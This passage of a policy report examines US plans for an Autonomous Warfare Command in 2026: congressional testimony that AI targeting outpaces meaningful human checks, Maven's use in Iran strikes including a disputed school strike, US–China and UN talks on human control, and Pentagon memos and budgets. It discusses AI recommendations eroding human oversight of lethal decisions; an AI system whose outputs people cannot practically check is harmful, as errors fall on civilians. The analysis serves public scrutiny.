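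The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass bills, examined that influence at a hearing on September 16, 2026. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) quoted the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. A person supervising several systems may lack the time or information to challenge a bad recommendation, yet remains formally responsible for the strike.

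Mysyshyn's argument is persuasive up to a point, and the Patriot cases support it, but less time per decision does not always mean worse decisions. Software that does the slow work of gathering images could in principle give an officer more time to judge them. Whether it does depends largely on how many targets commanders expect the officer to approve in a day. Oliverio noted that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its goals (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it).

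The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 made the issue urgent. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children.

The role of AI in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's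 CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

Palantir's reply and the press reports could both be right. If a database still listed the school as a military site, the software could have processed the entry as designed, and an officer could have approved the strike in good faith. The officer can catch that kind of error only with newer information than the software has, or time to look for it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can tell whether this happened, and the planned command will have trouble learning from the case.

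### Shenzhen and Geneva

Two diplomatic outcomes in November 2026 dealt with human control, but neither has yet placed a new obligation on the United States. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, this could be stricter than Directive 3000.09, depending on whether switching on an autonomous weapon counts as involvement in its later attacks. But no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), so the Pentagon has no text to follow.

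Governments agreed in Geneva on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. A nonbinding text would leave Directive 3000.09 as it is unless a defense secretary chose to change it. A treaty would bind the United States only if it joined, which would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

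## Work on the command after the panel

During the AUSA meeting, officials disclosed that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the successor to Replicator, had become part of a new task force. Over the next seven weeks, most of the visible work on the Autonomous Warfare Command was on documents, chiefly a one-page Pentagon schedule and a draft Senate spending bill.

### Task Force Autonomous Warfare

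Accounts differ on the new body's name and who is in charge. Breaking Defense, as summarized in *Media Monitor*, called it Task Force Autonomous Warfare and placed it inside Special Operations Command. According to *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026), Colonel Michael Penn called it Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare at AUSA on October 13. He said it reported directly to the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, Owen West.

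Both accounts are probably right. DAWG's staff had belonged to Special Operations Command, while the portfolio manager directed DAWG's missions and funding. In spring 2026 testimony published by Small Wars Journal, Special Operations Command said that the department led DAWG and that it was itself the only command providing DAWG with forces. The task force seems to have inherited this arrangement, with Special Operations Command supplying its people and West directing it.

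The change of name may still matter. DAWG was a development team, while a joint task force is usually a temporary formation with a commander and a specific job, and it can include units from several services. If the task force receives its own units, it could run drone operations, which Hegseth's June memo does not let the portfolio manager do. But neither account names the task force's commander or lists any forces, and the task force has a lower status than the sub-unified command Hegseth promised in April.

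Penn's own team, Task Force Easy, gives some idea of the daily work. It started under DAWG, though it is unclear whether it now belongs to the new task force or reports to West separately. It is focusing first on small attack drones that a pilot steers into the target by video feed, and it also works on ground robots. It leads the Pentagon's "pacesetter" work on Project Swarm Forge, an effort by the Chief Digital and AI Office to get machines in the field to work together. Penn is also to set up a drone team that will develop tactics and training standards and help the combat training centers evaluate new equipment.

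Penn said American forces were "slower, less effective" than their enemies at adapting new technology. He wanted an organization that keeps improving its drones, which he considered more important than buying a thousand of them. Hegseth made a similar argument at Quantico. Penn's approach also adds another team writing drone tactics, alongside the Navy's new center and the Marines' Attack Drone Team, so Senator Ted Budd's question about duplication is still fair.

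Under Project Agincourt, West and Max Strasiser are designing the future command, including the powers it will ask Congress for and the career paths it will offer. The task force, meanwhile, carries on DAWG's work with existing equipment. Its people already test drones and work out how to use them, which suggests that they would be a natural core for the command's staff. This is an inference from the task force's duties, however, and Special Operations Command might not want to give them up.

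### The November 30 memo

West and Strasiser set out their schedule in a one-page memo that Vincent obtained. They addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the directors of defense agencies and the combatant commanders. Most of the work falls to Project Agincourt itself:

- **December 4, 2026:** Project Agincourt must send implementation guidance to the joint force. By the same day it must direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics ("ratings" are the Navy's enlisted job categories). This is the only reported milestone that explicitly involves the services, which would then have to create or change the jobs.
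- **December 31, 2026:** Project Agincourt must confer with Congress about the acquisition powers and other service-like authorities it wants for the command. The milestone asks nothing of the services directly, but they have a strong interest in the result because some of these powers are now theirs.
- **January 7, 2027:** The Pentagon must send President Trump its choice of commander. The services would normally put forward candidates for a post like this, although the reported milestone does not tell them to.
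- **October 1, 2027:** The command is to reach initial operational capability.

It is unclear whether West and Strasiser met the first deadline, which fell two days after Vincent's report. The career instructions were already later than Hegseth's speech had suggested. Nine weeks earlier, he had described the new specialties as under way. Some training had gone ahead anyway. At AUSA, Major General Jason Slider, who commands the Army's special warfare school, told Breaking Defense that Army special operations was training robot technicians to adapt equipment to the mission, the enemy and the terrain.

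None of the milestones Vincent reported involves component commands, so the schedule sets no deadline for a service to open one. The implementation guidance may cover them.

The October 2027 goal is also more modest than it may sound, because an organization has initial operational capability when it can perform its basic tasks, even if it lacks many of its people and much of its equipment. Space Command opened in August 2019, declared initial capability two years later and reached full capability in December 2023. West and Strasiser have given themselves one year from Hegseth's announcement. Their success will depend partly on which tasks the Pentagon counts as basic.

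They wrote that the command's mission now had official approval. The mission is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems in large numbers, "deliver persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange", meaning the enemy should have to spend more than the United States. This wording could describe either a command that prepares drone units and hands them to regional commanders or one that runs attacks itself. It does not settle retired general David Deptula's question about who gives the orders in battle, or whether aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft belong to the command.

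The memo's fallback plan may matter more than its dates. If Congress does not pass legislation, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The Pentagon therefore intends to keep its schedule with or without Congress, so the command could open on time but without a permanent budget.

According to Vincent, West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth on the project to design the command, and West has taken leave from the Defense Innovation Unit to lead it. The June memo placed the portfolio manager under Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, so West appears to report to Hegseth on designing the command and to Feinberg on buying drones.

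### The commander and the headquarters

No nominee for commander was publicly known by early December. The January 7 deadline covers only the Pentagon's recommendation. Trump must then send a nomination to the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee would normally hold a hearing before the full Senate votes. The law requires the officer to have a joint qualification and a full tour in a joint post as a general or admiral, unless the President waives these requirements.

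Even if the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, Trump may not receive a name until more than three months after Hegseth promised at Quantico that a commander would start work "soon". Nominees customarily avoid acting as if the Senate had confirmed them, so the new commander may not take charge of the preparations until spring. By then West and Strasiser will have issued their guidance and made their case to Congress. The commander would inherit a plan written by a civilian and an enlisted sailor, and might want to change it with only a few months left. Hegseth could shorten the wait by having a serving four-star officer lead the preparations, and Vincent's phrase "first permanent commander" allows for a temporary one first.

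The Pentagon has not publicly chosen a headquarters either, and Vincent reported no deadline for the decision. Such decisions can take years because a headquarters brings jobs and construction money to its host state. The Air Force selected Huntsville, Alabama, for Space Command in January 2021. President Biden decided in 2023 to keep it in Colorado, and Trump chose Huntsville again in September 2025. Space Command operated from Colorado throughout the dispute, so the Autonomous Warfare Command could also start at a temporary site.

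### The defense authorization bills

Congress does not appear to have passed the legislation Hegseth wants, since West and Strasiser were still planning on November 30 for how to proceed without it. The main bill carrying it was the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists as reported to the Senate on June 15. Senate appropriators were still citing the bill by number in November.

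Trump can create a command by memorandum, so the bill's provision for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command matters mainly because it would grant the special testing authority and limited buying powers that DefenseScoop described in June. Even if Congress enacted that text unchanged, the command would get less than Hegseth sought at Quantico, where he also asked for authority over budgets and manpower.

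The House was working on its own bill, H.R. 8800, which required updates to the Pentagon's policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has drafts, amendment trackers and a link to the floor debate, but no text reconciling the House and Senate bills. If the House has no matching provision, Senate negotiators will have to persuade their House counterparts to accept the command.

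Project Agincourt has until December 31 to confer with Congress, but Congress has usually finished the annual bill during December. Pentagon officials' proposals could therefore arrive too late unless they have been discussing the details with congressional staff for some time. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and the next annual bill would normally come too late for the command's opening. Congress could act sooner through a separate law, but the command's first purchasing powers seem more likely to be delegated by Hegseth.

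### The drone budget

The authorization bill sets policy and recommends spending levels, but an appropriations bill provides the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's use on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

That bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican members. Of this, $3 billion is additional regular funding for DAWG, and another $2 billion would go to the counter-drone task force. The senators still used the name DAWG a month after officials disclosed that the group had been absorbed.

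The senators' $3 billion is about thirteen times what DAWG received for 2026, but less than 6 percent of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested. If it comes on top of the roughly $1 billion the Pentagon had put in the regular budget, the total would be about $4 billion. The senators wrote that they wanted to build more of this work into the regular budget. They could not have moved the whole request there without cutting other programs deeply or raising the budget total, so the gap does not necessarily mean they are hostile to drones.

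The senators also spread the drone money across the services, saying this would keep adaptation to drones a priority for the whole joint force. West can direct many of the services' drone purchases, so money in their accounts is still useful to him. A future commander, however, would depend on West's office or the services to spend it. The summary's passage on drones does not mention the new command.

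The Senate Appropriations Committee criticized the Pentagon's reliance on reconciliation in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It argued that companies are more willing to expand factories when they can count on orders every year, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" do not provide that certainty. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. That slow pace weakens acting comptroller Jules Hurst's case for funding drones through reconciliation, because the drone program is meant to move quickly. Myers reported that the command's own start-up money also depends on a reconciliation bill.

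Until a full-year appropriation becomes law, the Pentagon has to rely on continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that General Clark complained about at AUSA. Under these, DAWG's successor would have about $19 million a month, its 2026 funding rate, compared with the $4.6 billion a month implied by the Pentagon's request. Unless Congress made an exception, the successor would mostly be limited to work it had already begun, such as testing drones it already has. Project Agincourt's planning should suffer less, because it mainly needs staff who are already on the payroll.

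Reconciliation funding does not solve this problem either because, as the senators noted, continuing resolutions do not extend programs funded that way. A drone program that began with one-time money can therefore run out of funds while an older program continues.

### The panel's promises in early December

The table compares the three commitments made at AUSA with what had happened by early December. It uses the drone budget to measure the "generational" defense investment, although that investment covers more than drones.

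| Commitment | Ordered in writing | Funded | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Preparations only, in the September 30 and November 30 memos | No start-up money found | No law found |
| A component command in each service | Only the Army's likely component, in a memo from before the panel | No separate money found | No new law needed |
| "Generational" investment in drones | Not applicable | $3 billion for DAWG in a Senate draft; $54.6 billion requested | No full-year appropriation found |

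Component commands are the easiest of these for Hegseth to deliver, so the lack of a reported deadline for them is more surprising than the delays in Congress. West and Strasiser may reasonably want to define the command's scope first, since the Air Force cannot plan its component until it knows which of its aircraft the command will take.
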